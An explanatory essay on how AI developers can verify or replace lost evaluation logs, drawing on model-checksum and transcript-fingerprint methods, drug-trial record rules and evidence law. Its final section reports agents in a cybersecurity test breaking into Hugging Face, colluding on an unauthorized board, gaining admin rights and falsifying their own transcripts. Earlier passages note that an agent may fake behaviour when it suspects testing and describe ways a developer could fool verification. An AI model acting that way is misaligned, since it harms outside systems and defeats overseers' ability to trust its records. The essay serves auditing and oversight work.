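If the developer recorded a checksum of the weights at the time of the original run, it can compare that checksum with one computed from its current files. A match shows that the files are identical, but a mismatch doesn't prove that the model behaves differently, because converting the weights to another file format changes the checksum without changing the model's behavior. The check also doesn't detect changes outside the files, such as a different system prompt, or confirm that the server loaded those files.

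Checksums can also verify the rest of the setup. Dhuri (2026), in *Specification Before Generation*, tested how five models wrote code with and without a page of rules in the prompt, and published a manifest with a checksum for each of the 100 prompts. Anyone who repeats the test can use the manifest to confirm that the prompts are identical. The prompt checksums don't verify the five models' weights, though, and users of a closed model can't compute a checksum for its weights.

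Without a checksum, the developer can compare outputs. Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, treat this as a standard statistical problem of whether two samples come from the same distribution. The tester needs answers from the old model and the new one to the same prompts at the same settings. For any two answers to one prompt, the test counts the positions at which both have the same token. It then averages these counts over pairs of old answers (A), pairs of new answers (B) and pairs with one of each (C), and computes

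A + B − 2C.

If the model hasn't changed, an old and a new answer should match about as much as two old answers or two new ones, and the result should be close to zero. Suppose two old answers share 12 tokens on average, two new ones share 14, and an old and a new one share 10. The result is 12 + 14 − 2 × 10 = 6. To see whether chance could produce a result that large, the tester repeatedly shuffles the old and new answers together, splits them at random and recalculates the result.

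The test caught a typical change, such as quantization or a hidden watermark in the text, 77% of the time, using 25 prompts and an average of ten answers to each. In the summer of 2024, Gao and colleagues applied it to 31 commercial endpoints for Meta's Llama models, at a cost of less than a dollar per audit, and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released.

Passing this test is only moderate evidence that nothing has changed. If the developer thinks there is a 50% chance that the model has changed, and the test would catch the change 77% of the time with a 5% false alarm rate, a pass raises the probability that the model is unchanged to about 81%. The test was much worse at distinguishing 16-bit weights from full-precision ones. Because it uses ordinary answers, it would also probably miss a change that affects one response in a thousand, and those rare responses may be the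 harmful ones.

The old answers can come from logs of other tests on the same snapshot, if those logs include enough answers to the same prompts.

Hosted models can be checked more cheaply, but only against a baseline from before the change. Chauvin and colleagues search for prompts where the two most likely first tokens have almost equal probability, like the near-tie between "know" and "have" that disrupted greedy decoding. At the lowest temperature, even a tiny change to the model can break such a tie and visibly change the mix of first tokens. This costs about a thirtieth as much as comparable methods that also use only the model's output. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* uses the probabilities that some providers return with each token, and can detect a single step of extra training.

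These methods are so sensitive that they may flag changes that don't affect safety. For example, new hardware can change the outcome of a near-tie without making the agent more dangerous. A stable baseline is good evidence that the model is the same. If the methods flag a change, the developer should investigate it before relying on the rerun.

### Checking which model wrote a text

A developer may also have to show that a given model produced a given transcript. A mathematical proof of the whole computation would be ideal, but producing one was far too slow in 2025. *TOPLOC* (Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues, 2025) cites a system that takes 986 seconds per token for a model with 13 billion weights, or about 23 days for a 2,000-token answer.

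While a model generates text, TOPLOC records the 128 largest values in the model's last internal layer for every 32 tokens and compresses them into a 258-byte fingerprint. A verifier who has the weights, the text and the fingerprints can later run the whole text through the model in one pass and compare the values, allowing for rounding. For 300 transcripts of 20,000 tokens each, the fingerprints would take about 48 megabytes.

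In Ong and colleagues' tests, the fingerprint method caught every change of model and every altered system prompt, with no false alarms across different GPUs. They warn that light extra training and minor prompt edits are much harder to detect. The method also fails to catch a provider that generates the text with a cheaper model and then runs it through the expensive one to make the fingerprints.

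Karvonen and colleagues explain that this last gap is serious because the fingerprint shows only that the model could have processed the text, not that the model generated it. A dishonest developer could write 300 harmless transcripts by hand, run them through the real model, save the fingerprints and pass the check.

Their own method, Token-DiFR, closes much of this gap by using the seed. The verifier needs the weights, the saved text, the seed and the exact sampling rule. At each position, it feeds in the saved text up to that point and works out which token the model should have picked next. Under SGLang's sampling rule, this is the token with the highest value of z_i + T·g_i, which is the earlier formula multiplied by T. The method then measures how far the saved token's value falls below the highest value.

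Suppose the temperature is 1 and the raw scores are 3.0 for "keep" and 1.0 for "delete". If the seed gives them random numbers of 0.2 and 2.5, the totals are 3.2 and 3.5, so the model should have written "delete". If the transcript has "keep", the gap is 0.3. Rounding can swap two nearly tied tokens, but it rarely produces large gaps. The verifier averages the gaps over many tokens and compares that average with the averages from honest runs on different machines.

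The verifier always continues from the saved text, so a mismatch at one position doesn't affect the next, as it would in a regenerated log. In honest runs, more than 98% of tokens matched. The method reliably detected weights cut to 4 bits with 300 tokens, but needed thousands to detect smaller changes. For one of the three models, it could not reliably detect a temperature of 1.1 instead of 1.0 when the honest runs came from several kinds of hardware.

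Outsiders can't use either method on a closed model without the provider's help, because both require the weights. When the model is an agent, the verifier also doesn't check the tools' replies, since the model didn't write them. A developer could insert a false error message that stops the agent from doing harm, let the real model respond to it, and produce a transcript that passes at every token. Someone would have to check the tools' replies separately.

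Karvonen and colleagues' method can confirm that the stated snapshot produced a rerun's transcripts, but it can't show which weights produced the lost ones. The hypothetical developer may still be able to check this indirectly if it ran another test on the same model in the same week and still has the transcripts and seeds. It can replay those transcripts through the weights it has now. A close match would be good evidence that it kept the right snapshot, provided its records show that both tests used the same one.

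## How clinical trials and drug testing treat missing records

A developer that can prove it reran the right snapshot still has a new record in place of the old one. Drug regulators have dealt with this problem for decades, because the companies that want to sell a medicine also run or pay for most of the tests used to decide whether they can. The regulators' rules don't apply to AI evaluations, but they show which missing records regulators excuse, which they don't, and what they accept instead.

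### Source records and audit trails

In a clinical trial, a source record is the first written account of what happened, such as a nurse's note that a patient took a tablet at 8 a.m. The company analyzes a database built from these records, and inspectors check the database against them. In an AI evaluation, the transcript corresponds to the nurse's note and the summary to the company's table of results.

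Regulators in Europe, the United States, Japan and elsewhere share a guideline for trials called ICH E6. Its third revision dates from January 2025 and took effect in the European Union that July. Under the European Medicines Agency's *ICH E6(R3) Guideline for Good Clinical Practice* (2026), source records should be attributable, legible, contemporaneous, original, accurate and complete. Inspectors call the whole list ALCOA, after the initials of the first five. For a nurse's note that a patient took a tablet at 8 a.m., this means that the note identifies the nurse, others can read it, the nurse wrote it at the time, it is the first record and not a later rewrite, and the patient did take the tablet at 8 a.m.

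A certified copy can replace an original record. Someone must have verified, with a dated signature, that the copy contains the same information, including any metadata (such as times and user names) needed to interpret it. No signature is needed if the copy was made by a process shown to work reliably.

An audit trail is a time-stamped record of who created, changed or deleted data, and why. The US regulation on electronic records, 21 CFR Part 11, requires computers to generate it automatically. According to the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations, companies must also be able to detect altered records and retrieve records for as long as they must keep them. The Code of Federal Regulations (2003) adds that a change must not obscure what the record showed before. The European Medicines Agency's text has the same rule and tells companies not to switch audit trails off.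 They may edit one only in rare cases, such as to remove a patient's name entered by mistake, and they must log the edit and the reason.

### What a regenerated log can satisfy

The hypothetical developer's 300 new transcripts can meet every requirement on the list if it files them as the log of a second run, but they fail several if it presents them as the log of the first.

| Requirement | As the log of the rerun | As a replacement for the lost log |
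|---|---|---|
| Attributable | yes | no, it identifies whoever did the rerun |
| Legible | yes | yes |
| Contemporaneous | yes | no, it dates from after the release |
| Original | yes | no |
| Accurate | an evaluator can check | unknown without some trace of the old outputs |
| Complete | an evaluator can check | unknown, for the same reason |

An exact regeneration comes closest to qualifying as a certified copy. Matching it against checksums made before the loss would verify its text, much as a certified copy requires. But the new log would have new timestamps, and it would not show which machine ran the original test, which attempts crashed, or whether anyone stopped and restarted the run. At best, it is a certified copy of the outputs alone. An automatic backup from the day of the run has none of these problems, and it remains a valid copy after the original is lost.

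Under the European Medicines Agency's text, anyone who corrects an entry should support the correction with source records from around the time of the original entry. Suppose the original run recorded no harmful actions, the rerun shows two, and the developer suspects that the old grader missed some. The developer can't change the old zero to a two, because the new transcripts are not from the time of the original entry. It should leave the old figure and report the new one beside it.

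Companies may destroy trial data once the legally required retention period ends. Until then, they should keep backups and periodically test their procedures for recovering data. The guideline also warns that losing data already collected can bias a trial's results and lead to wrong conclusions about a drug's safety.

### The RECORD 4 trial

The RECORD 4 trial compared rivaroxaban (Xarelto), a drug that prevents blood clots, with an older drug, enoxaparin, in 3,148 patients having a knee replaced. Bayer ran the trial and hired a contractor to monitor it. In July 2008 Johnson & Johnson submitted the trial to the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), along with three similar trials, RECORD 1 to 3. The FDA's *Other Review(s)*, a file of staff reviews of the drug, includes a May 2011 memo in which the agency's inspection division recommended treating all RECORD 4 data as unreliable.

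Lost records were part of the reason. One hospital had a policy of periodically throwing out its nursing notes, which were the evidence that patients had received the study drug. For one of its main analyses, Bayer kept only those patients from this hospital whose database entries a monitor had verified. The inspection division still classed the hospital's data as unreliable. At another site, staff had rewritten worksheets without keeping the originals, and a later audit confirmed that someone had falsified signatures and the source data of at least 19 patients. At a third site, auditors found that medical records were missing for ten of the 46 enrolled patients, and nursing notes for seven more.

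The memo also describes faults unrelated to lost records. The protocol required sites to assign each patient to a drug before surgery, but they assigned 1,227 patients (39%) afterwards. Auditors judged the contractor's monitoring inadequate for 63% of the patients they checked. Eight of the 16 sites that the FDA or outside auditors examined had produced unreliable data. If those 16 had been a random sample of the trial's 130 sites, the true share of unreliable sites could plausibly have been anywhere from a quarter to three quarters. That range is only a rough guide, because the auditors deliberately included the largest sites.

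When the FDA asked for better proof that patients at eight sites across the four trials had received the right drug, Johnson & Johnson sent staff back to seven of those sites. Only one could supply enough evidence. The company also had another contractor recheck every site in RECORD 4, which turned up 504 unreported adverse events, as well as 28 unreported serious ones, but no new deaths or blood clots. The 504 were split almost evenly between the two drugs, 260 with rivaroxaban and 244 with enoxaparin, and the company argued that its conclusions had not changed.

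The reviewer wrote that the new events provoked "more concern than reassurance". If monitoring had missed so much, it might also have missed faults in the scans for blood clots, on which the main result depended. This argument is reasonable, and it also applies to reruns. A developer that searches its surviving logs after a loss and finds 20 ungraded attempts learns something about those attempts, but it also learns that its records are worse than it thought.

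The hospital destroyed its nursing notes, though the FDA memo doesn't suggest that it did so to hide anything. The data lost their value because nobody could confirm who had received which drug. An AI evaluation would have the equivalent gap if the record of which snapshot the developer tested, and under which system prompt, were missing. A count of harmful actions would then be of little use, because nobody could establish which model it describes.

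The reviewer didn't automatically extend the verdict to the other trials. In RECORD 1, three of the 11 audited sites also had serious gaps in their drug records, but the memo concludes that this was too little to condemn every site in the trial. The drug reached the market, and Demasi's *Lancet is under pressure to retract “unreliable” paper as investigation drags on* reports more than 80 million prescriptions in the United States alone. A claim about a drug can still hold after one trial is lost if other trials support it, just as a claim about a model can still hold after one run is lost. But as that title indicates, RECORD 4 was still in the medical literature years later, where doctors could go on citing it. An old safety summary can likewise stay in circulation long after its log is lost, unless the developer attaches a notice of the loss.

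### Repeating a whole study

Before a company can sell a generic drug, it usually has to show that the generic produces about the same drug levels in the blood as the brand-name version. In a typical bioequivalence study, a few dozen volunteers take both versions at different times, and a laboratory measures the drug in their blood plasma. The main results are ratios, such as the peak level from the generic divided by the peak level from the brand. Regulators normally require the 90% confidence interval for that ratio to lie between 80% and 125%.

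Many companies hire contractors for this work. In April 2016 the FDA announced that it would not accept studies from Semler Research, a contractor in Bangalore, because FDA inspectors had found that volunteers' samples had been swapped and manipulated. Companies that had relied on Semler had to repeat the studies elsewhere. In September 2021 the agency also announced that it would not accept studies from two more Indian contractors, Synchron Research Services and Panexcell Clinical Lab.

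Regulators therefore do accept repeating a study as a remedy for bad data, even when the cause was misconduct. The company submits the repeat as a new study, with its own protocol, volunteers, samples and dates, and doesn't put the new blood levels into the old report. Regulators use the new study to judge the drug and keep the old one on file as rejected.

Sometimes a regulator can check a study without repeating it because the original samples still exist. *Reanalysis of Plasma Samples Collected from a CRO* (2025) describes how the FDA developed its own method for measuring rivaroxaban and applied it to stored plasma from a contractor's study of a generic version. The FDA's figures differed from the contractor's in a way that suggested the contractor had changed the volume of plasma it analyzed, probably to make the ratio of peak levels look lower.

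Laboratories can retest stored plasma, much as evaluators can regrade saved model outputs. If the contractor had thrown the plasma away, a new study could still have shown whether the generic matched the brand, but it could not have exposed what the contractor did. Likewise, if the original transcripts are gone, rerunning an AI evaluation can test the safety result but cannot reveal what happened in the original run.

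### Retesting a failed sample

The closest parallel to a quick rerun of an evaluation comes from the laboratories that test each batch of a drug before sale. They call a result outside the approved limits "out of specification". Testing another portion of the sample may take only a few hours, so a laboratory that wants to sell the batch is tempted to keep testing until a portion passes.

The FDA uses the term "testing into compliance" for retesting a failed batch until it passes and then disregarding the earlier result. In *United States v. Barr Laboratories* (1993), the agency asked a federal court in New Jersey to stop a generic drug maker from doing this, among other practices. Judge Alfred Wolin ruled that a company can't retest this way and has to investigate a failure before it can discount it.

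Under the FDA's guidance on out-of-specification results, issued in 2006 and revised in 2022, the analyst should keep the solutions from the failed test and work with a supervisor to look for a laboratory error, such as a wrong dilution or a faulty instrument. The next step depends on whether they find one.

- **They find an error and document it.** The failed result is void, and the retest replaces it. The laboratory still keeps the data from the void test, with an explanation.
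- **They find no error.** The company extends the investigation to the factory, and may retest the original sample, preferably with a different analyst. It must have set the maximum number of retests in advance. Passing retests don't void the failure, and the company has to consider all the results together when it decides whether to release the batch.

A retest can therefore replace a first result only when someone has found out what went wrong with the first test. A developer that has lost its log will struggle to meet this rule. In the earlier case, the old summary recorded that the agent had once switched off its monitoring software. With the transcript, the developer might have shown that the grader misread a harmless command, and could then have voided and replaced the result. Without the transcript, it has nothing to investigate, so the harmful action stays in the count and a clean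 rerun is reported beside it.

If the old summary shows no harm, as in the main example, there is no failed result to investigate. The rule becomes relevant if the rerun goes badly. A developer that finds two harmful actions in its new transcripts can't put them down to a glitch and run the test again unless it can identify the glitch. (Five tries, as calculated earlier, let an agent with a 1% rate of harm pass 22% of the time.)

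### When missing records count as evidence of misconduct

Setting data aside is different from accusing someone of inventing them. The US rule on research misconduct, 42 CFR Part 93, covers research funded by the Public Health Service, which includes most federally funded medical research. It defines misconduct as fabrication, falsification or plagiarism, and missing records count as evidence of it only under certain conditions.

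Under the 2005 version, an institution had to show that the accused researcher had the records and destroyed them, had the opportunity to keep records and didn't, or kept records but failed to produce them in time. It also had to show that the researcher acted intentionally, knowingly or recklessly, and that the conduct departed significantly from accepted practice in the field. The current version, which institutions have had to follow since January 2026, is narrower. Destroying records counts as evidence if the researcher did it intentionally or knowingly after learning of the allegations. Failing to provide records counts if the researcher claims to have them but refuses to hand them over.

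A developer whose disk failed would meet neither condition, and neither would one that deleted its logs on a fixed schedule before anyone raised a question. Courts also consider fault and bad faith before they penalize a party for lost evidence. But clearing the developer of blame doesn't restore the evidence, as the hospital with the purged nursing notes shows, so whether the result still has support is a separate question.

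The same rule is much stricter about disguised replacements. Falsification includes changing or omitting data so that the research record no longer represents the research accurately. If a researcher lost a set of measurements, repeated the experiment and filed the new measurements under the old date, the record would describe an experiment that didn't happen that day. This could be falsification even if every new measurement was correct. An honest researcher who loses data in an excusable accident can therefore commit misconduct by trying to tidy the record. The rule doesn't cover most AI developers, but a backdated evaluation log would mislead its readers in the same way.

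### How far the comparison holds

Some of the reasons regulators are strict don't apply to AI. To repeat RECORD 4, a company would have had to recruit thousands more surgical patients and expose them to the risks of a trial. The new patients would also have differed from the old ones in age, health and other ways. The made-up developer can rerun its 300 attempts quickly on an exact copy of the same weights, without harming anyone as long as the test is sealed off. For a claim about the model, the original transcripts are therefore easier to replace than a patient's records. Rejecting a safety result forever because of a lost log would make little sense if a well-run replication could settle the question within a week.

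Because evaluations are cheap to repeat, they are also easier to abuse than clinical trials. A developer can run an evaluation five times in an afternoon and submit the best result without anyone outside the team finding out, while a company couldn't hide five runs of a 3,000-patient trial from the hospitals, ethics committees and patients involved. The laboratory rules are the better model because regulators wrote them for tests that are cheap to repeat. They allow retests but require the laboratory to limit the number beforehand and report every result.

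A trial also leaves records with many organizations. When Johnson & Johnson needed proof that patients had received the right drug, it could look for that proof in hospitals it didn't own. An AI developer may hold the only copy of its transcripts, settings and audit trail, and an employee with enough access could alter all three. This weakens any assurance the developer gives about a lost log, and it is a reason to be stricter about who keeps the records in AI evaluations than in trials.

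The rules for dismissing a bad result after clean retests should also be stricter for AI than for drug laboratories. Suppose a test finds that a ground-up sample of tablets contains 85% of the labeled dose, and seven retests of the same powder all give about 99%. If the powder is well mixed, it has a single true content, so the 85% was probably an error even if nobody finds the cause. But an agent may do harm only rarely, so a clean rerun gives no reason to think the first observation was a mistake, as in the case of the switched-off monitor.

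The European Medicines Agency asks that the precautions for trial records be proportionate to the risk to patients and the importance of the data. A developer could reasonably apply the same principle by deleting the logs of an informal test after a month, while keeping certified copies and an audit trail for any test it cites when deciding to release a model.

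## How courts and forensic investigators treat lost evidence

A certified copy of a log is useful only if the developer can later show that nobody has changed it. Police laboratories face the same problem with blood samples and seized laptops, so they keep a chain of custody, a record of who held each piece of evidence and what they did to it. For a blood sample, the record lists the nurse who drew the blood, the officer who carried it and the analyst who tested it, with times and signatures. A gap in the chain leaves a period when someone could have tampered with the sample, though it doesn't prove that anyone did.

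### Copies, hashes and deposits

Digital evidence is easier to protect than blood because it can be copied exactly. An examiner who receives a laptop normally copies the whole drive, locks the original away and examines only the copy. If the examination damages a file, the examiner can make another copy.

The examiner shows that the copy matches the original by comparing their cryptographic hashes. A cryptographic hash is a checksum designed so that nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same value. SHA-256, a widely used hash, turns a file of any size into 256 bits. That allows about 10^77 values, so two different files will practically never share one by accident.

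A hash stored beside the file can reveal accidental changes but not tampering by an insider, who could replace the hash too. The developer should deposit the hash with an outsider who records when it arrived, such as an auditor or a time-stamping service. The outsider doesn't need to see the log, so this also works for secret tests. The deposit shows that the log existed by that date. To show that the log isn't older than its stated date, the developer can include in it something that nobody could have known earlier, such as that day's lottery numbers.

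Each transcript needs its own hash. If a single hash covers an archive of all 300 transcripts and one goes missing, nobody can use that hash to check the other 299.

### Chaining each log to the last

A developer that tests models every day can link the hashes, so that one deposit protects all the earlier logs too. Each hash then depends on the new log and on the previous hash:

h_i = H(log_i, h_{i−1}).

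As a simplified example, suppose the software reduces each log to a three-digit number and starts the chain with a hash of 0. For each new log, it multiplies the previous hash by 7, adds the log's number and keeps the last three digits as the new hash.

| Log | Number | Calculation | Hash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monday | 412 | 7 × 0 + 412 = 412 | 412 |
| Tuesday | 230 | 7 × 412 + 230 = 3,114 | 114 |
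| Wednesday | 655 | 7 × 114 + 655 = 1,453 | 453 |

On Wednesday evening the developer deposits the last hash, 453, with an auditor. A month later, someone deletes a harmful action from Monday's log, which changes its number to 413. The three hashes become 413, 121 and 502, and the last no longer matches the deposited hash. With this toy rule, the culprit could restore the match by also changing Tuesday's number to 223, but nobody knows how to find such a change with SHA-256.

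The match proves that nobody has changed the three logs since Wednesday evening, but not that they were accurate then. If the grader missed a harmful action on Monday, or someone edited Monday's log on Tuesday and recomputed the hashes before the deposit, the chain preserves the false entry. A developer could also run a test five times and add only the most favorable log to the chain.

The chain also doesn't prove that a log still exists, because nobody can recover a log's text from its hash. Suppose Tuesday's log disappears but all three hashes survive. The auditor can still check Wednesday's log, since that requires Tuesday's hash but not Tuesday's log. The developer can also check whether a regenerated Tuesday log is an exact copy. But the developer can't replace the missing log with one from a new replication undetected, because the new log would produce a different hash.

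### Proving what a lost document said

American courts have rules for documents that no longer exist. The University of Iowa's *Article X. Contents of Writings, Recordings, and Photographs (Rules 1001-1008)* reproduces them from the Federal Rules of Evidence. To prove what a document says, a party must normally produce the original. An accurate printout of electronic data counts as an original, and courts usually accept a duplicate too.

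Rule 1004 allows other evidence of the content if all the originals are lost or destroyed, unless the party offering it lost or destroyed them in bad faith. The UNC School of Government's *Other Evidence of Contents [Rule 1004]* describes a North Carolina case in which a court let a witness describe voicemails saved on a phone that the victim had lost. The court heard testimony about reasonable efforts to find the phone, and the defendant had not alleged bad faith. Courts generally exclude such evidence if nobody looked for the original.

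Rule 1006 lets a party summarize records that are too long to examine in court, but the other side must be able to inspect the records themselves. The made-up developer can't offer that for its old summary, because the transcripts are gone. It could still offer the summary under Rule 1004 as evidence of what the log contained, if it gave an innocent explanation for the loss and satisfied the other rules of evidence. Even if the court admitted the summary, the jury would still decide whether the log ever existed and whether the summary reflects it accurately.

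The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, ruled on evidence similar to a regenerated log in *Lee M. Seiler v. Lucasfilm, Ltd* (1987). Seiler, a graphic artist, argued that the walking machines in *The Empire Strikes Back* copied creatures he had published in 1976 and 1977. He had no drawings from before the film's release in 1980, so he offered "reconstructions" he had made afterwards. After a seven-day hearing, the trial judge found that Seiler had lost or destroyed the originals in bad faith and excluded the reconstructions, and the appeals court agreed.

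The court worried about fraud, but two of its concerns also apply to honest people. Seiler made the reconstructions four to seven years after the originals, so his memory might have faded. Seeing the film might also have influenced him without his noticing. A developer that reruns a test likewise knows which result it hopes to match, and may favor the settings that produce it.

Seiler had deposited his reconstructions with the Copyright Office in 1981, and he argued that the resulting certificate made them admissible. The court replied that the certificate did not establish whether they matched the originals. A hash that a developer deposits after a rerun has the same weakness, because it establishes only the date and content of the new log.

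The ruling allows some reconstructions. If Seiler had shown that he lost the originals without bad faith, the judge would have admitted the reconstructions and the jury would have decided how accurate they were.

### When a party loses electronic data

Rule 1004 covers what a party may use in place of a lost record, while Rule 37(e) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure covers what a court may do to the party that lost it. According to the Federal Judicial Center's *Amendments to the Federal Rules of Practice and Procedure* (2015), the court must first find that the party should have preserved the data for litigation, that it failed to take reasonable steps to do so, and that nobody can restore or replace the data through additional discovery (the process of obtaining evidence from the other side and from third parties).

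If the loss harms the other side's case, the court may order measures no greater than necessary to cure that harm. It may impose severe penalties only if it finds that the party that lost the data intended to deprive the other side of them. According to the legal website e-Discovery Team, the court may then presume that the lost data were unfavorable to that party, tell the jury that it may or must presume so, or decide the whole case against that party.

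Perkins Coie, a law firm, notes that the rule doesn't apply to data lost before the duty to preserve them arose, which happens when a party can reasonably anticipate a lawsuit or government investigation. If the developer's disk failed in March and a customer unexpectedly threatened to sue in May because the agent had deleted the customer's records, the rule would not apply. If the logs survived until June and were then erased by an automatic deletion schedule that nobody had switched off, the court could order measures to repair the harm. If an engineer erased them to keep them from the customer, the court might tell the jury that it must presume the logs were unfavorable to the developer.

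Robinson (2026), who runs a publication on electronic evidence, argues that these duties can cover agent and evaluation logs once litigation is reasonably likely. He recommends that, before anyone asks for the logs, companies decide how long to keep them and who is responsible for them.

A developer would have a weak argument that a fresh replication "replaces" the lost data, and that the rule therefore shouldn't apply, because the new transcripts differ from the lost ones. The argument would be much stronger for an exact regeneration with matching hashes, which contains the same text as the original, like a copy of a lost email found in the recipient's inbox.

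### Destroyed samples and bad faith

In criminal cases, the U.S. Constitution limits what the state may do after it loses evidence that could have helped the defendant. The Supreme Court case *California v. Trombetta* (1984) concerned drivers who had failed a breath test. The machine recorded their alcohol levels, but the police kept no breath samples, so the drivers couldn't have their breath retested. The breath samples are roughly analogous to an AI evaluation's transcripts, and the readings to its summary.

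The Court ruled unanimously for the state. It held that the duty to preserve evidence applies only when the evidence's value to the defense was apparent before it was destroyed and the defendant can't reasonably obtain comparable evidence. The breath samples met neither condition. The Court relied heavily on the machine's reliability. California's health department had certified it, and each test included two independent measurements that had to agree closely, with blank runs to clear traces of alcohol. Defendants could also inspect the machine and its weekly calibration results, and question the officer who had used it.

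This reasoning supports giving some weight to an old summary. If the developer still has the original grader and a record of how often it erred on cases with known answers, an outsider can judge how far to trust the reported zero. But a breath test measures one quantity in a standard way, while an agent can do harm in ways the grader's designers didn't anticipate, so testing the grader on known cases doesn't reveal what it missed in the lost transcripts.

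*Arizona v. Youngblood* (1988) was a harder case. A jury had convicted Larry Youngblood of abducting and assaulting a ten-year-old boy, mainly on the boy's identification of him. The police had failed to refrigerate the boy's clothing, and experts testified that timely tests on properly preserved samples might have cleared Youngblood. The Supreme Court upheld the conviction, ruling that losing evidence that is only potentially useful doesn't violate due process unless the police acted in bad faith.

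Three justices dissented, arguing that the Constitution guarantees a fair trial and "not merely a 'good faith' try at a fair trial". Justice Stevens agreed with the result but thought that losing evidence could sometimes make a trial unfair even when the state acted in good faith. In this case, he took the verdict to suggest that the evidence was immaterial, because the jurors had convicted even after the trial judge told them they could hold its loss against the state.

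According to the Innocence Project's *Larry Youngblood*, the police tested the degraded samples in 2000 with newer DNA technology, and the results cleared Youngblood. A DNA database later matched the samples to another man, whom a court convicted in 2002. The other evidence had made the jurors confident, but it gave them little indication of what the samples would have shown. A clean rerun can create similar confidence about a lost log. The case also gives developers a reason to keep damaged files, which someone may later be able to read.

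A safety reviewer should be stricter with the party that lost the evidence than the courts were in these two decisions. In *Youngblood*, the defendant had to prove that the police acted in bad faith. Under Rule 1004, as the Ninth Circuit applied it, Seiler had to show that he hadn't lost his originals in bad faith. A developer that relies on a lost log to support its safety claim is in Seiler's position, so it should have to explain the loss.

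### Experiments in court

Courts also admit experiments carried out after the event. The Ninth Circuit's *2.11 Tests and Experiments*, a model jury instruction, warns that the conditions of a test may not duplicate those of the incident, and leaves the test's weight to the jurors. The accompanying notes say the conditions needn't be identical if they are substantially similar. One court admitted a test of how easily a carpet sample burned, even though the test fire differed from the actual one.

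How closely an experiment must match the original conditions depends on its purpose. The Michigan Courts' *Demonstrative Evidence* distinguishes experiments that recreate an event from those that illustrate an expert's testimony, which don't have to replicate the event exactly. vLex, a legal publisher, reports that courts typically require the identical weapon and the same type of ammunition for tests of how widely a shotgun scatters its pellets.

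The New York State Courts' *11.09. Demonstration or Experiment* gives examples of tests that courts rejected. In one robbery case, the victim had recognized a masked robber's voice after 20 to 25 minutes of conversation. The defense wanted to test whether she could identify the voice of the defendant's brother from two short sentences, two years after she had last heard him. The court refused because the test would not have duplicated the original conditions. In another case, the defendant offered a recording to demonstrate a speech defect, and the court excluded it because he could have faked the defect. An AI agent that suspects it is being tested may also fake its behavior. If it does so in both the original run and the rerun, the results may agree without showing how the agent behaves in ordinary use.

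The Fifth Circuit, another federal appeals court, discussed a test in *Barnes*, a case about whether a car's motor had come loose and made the accelerator stick. The testers used a modified race car with its motor bolted directly to the frame. When they loosened the bolts, the motor lifted and jammed the accelerator. The test showed what a motor would do without secure bolts, but not whether the motor in the crashed car had come loose.

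Like the *Barnes* test, a replication can show what tends to happen under similar conditions, but not what happened the first time.

Seiler made both the original drawings and the reconstructions, but the reconstructions were worth only as much as their resemblance to the lost originals. A developer who reruns the same model to replace a lost log has the same problem, unless the new transcripts match a hash or some other trace of that log.

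Experiments can still support conclusions about a past event when the behavior is repeatable. A carpet that burns quickly in every test probably burned quickly in the hotel fire. An agent's rare harmful actions aren't repeatable in this way.

### The OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) used incomplete records to try to establish what the agents had done. Two METR employees and a researcher from the safety group Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI's offices. They worked with about 1,300 transcripts and a copy of an unauthorized message board where the agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

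Most of the transcripts were missing a small part of the agent's activity. Some ended too early, and others lost a stretch when the agent's computing environment reset to an earlier state. To estimate how much was missing, the investigators picked 100 messages from the board at random and searched the transcripts for the point where an agent wrote each one. They found it for 93 and probably identified the agent behind six more. METR concluded that the transcripts captured a little over 90% of the activity on the board. With a sample of 100, seven untraced messages are consistent with a true untraced share of about 3% to 14%.

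This check worked because the board and the transcripts were separate records of the same events. It also exposed gaps in an earlier set of about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. When OpenAI repeated the check on roughly 300 messages about the attack, it could trace only a quarter of them to that set. METR warned that it might be missing important events, and OpenAI then supplied a much more complete set. The investigators learned only from the new set that agents had falsified some entries in their own transcripts.

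The transcripts also lacked times for individual actions. They gave only an approximate start and end, and OpenAI said it wasn't feasible to recover the rest in the time available. The investigators looked for steps where an agent had seen the real time, for instance by checking its computer's clock, and assumed the steps in between were evenly spaced. If an agent saw 14:00 at step 100 and 14:30 at step 160, this method would place step 120 at 14:10.

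OpenAI then retrieved the exact times of 20 actions to check the reconstruction. Ten were moments when the agent had seen the time, and the reconstruction was right to within a few seconds. The other ten fell between such moments, and the estimates were right to within a few minutes. Even if those ten were a random sample, up to 26% of the other estimates of this kind could be badly wrong, at 95% confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/10)). A larger test hid about 139,000 known times one by one and estimated each from its neighbors, with a median error of 12 seconds. But that test over-represented stretches with many known times, and its worst estimate was about nine hours off.

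Unlike Seiler, METR could compare its reconstruction with part of the original. It also generated no new behavior. Every estimated time came from traces the July run left behind, so the result was evidence about that run.

The chain of custody had a gap. By July 19, according to OpenAI, agents had gained administrator rights over the system that held the message board, and OpenAI didn't copy the board until July 20. METR thought the agents were unlikely to have materially altered the board but couldn't rule it out. If OpenAI had given an outsider a hash of the board on July 13, when the period under investigation ended, anyone could have checked whether the earlier messages had changed since then.

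Despite these problems, the investigators established that about 1,200 agents used the board and about 700 joined the attack. One agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on July 10, the attack spread on July 11, and it wound down after many agents stopped on July 12. The agents' recorded reasoning suggested that they mainly wanted to learn how the test was scored, and that they knew the attack was outside their task. A few missing passages per transcript could hardly overturn findings that appeared in hundreds of transcripts and on the board. But the gaps could have hidden rare events, and METR couldn't rule out a few stronger cases of deception than those it found. METR also relied heavily on AI agents to read the transcripts, and these ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack.

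Outside records also helped. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that Hugging Face counted about 17,600 automated actions over two and a half days in its own forensic analysis. Developers can't rely on having a second record like this. Robinson notes that neither of the two affected organizations Anthropic had contacted about the separate incidents it disclosed that summer had noticed anything. In such cases, the developer's log may be the only detailed account.

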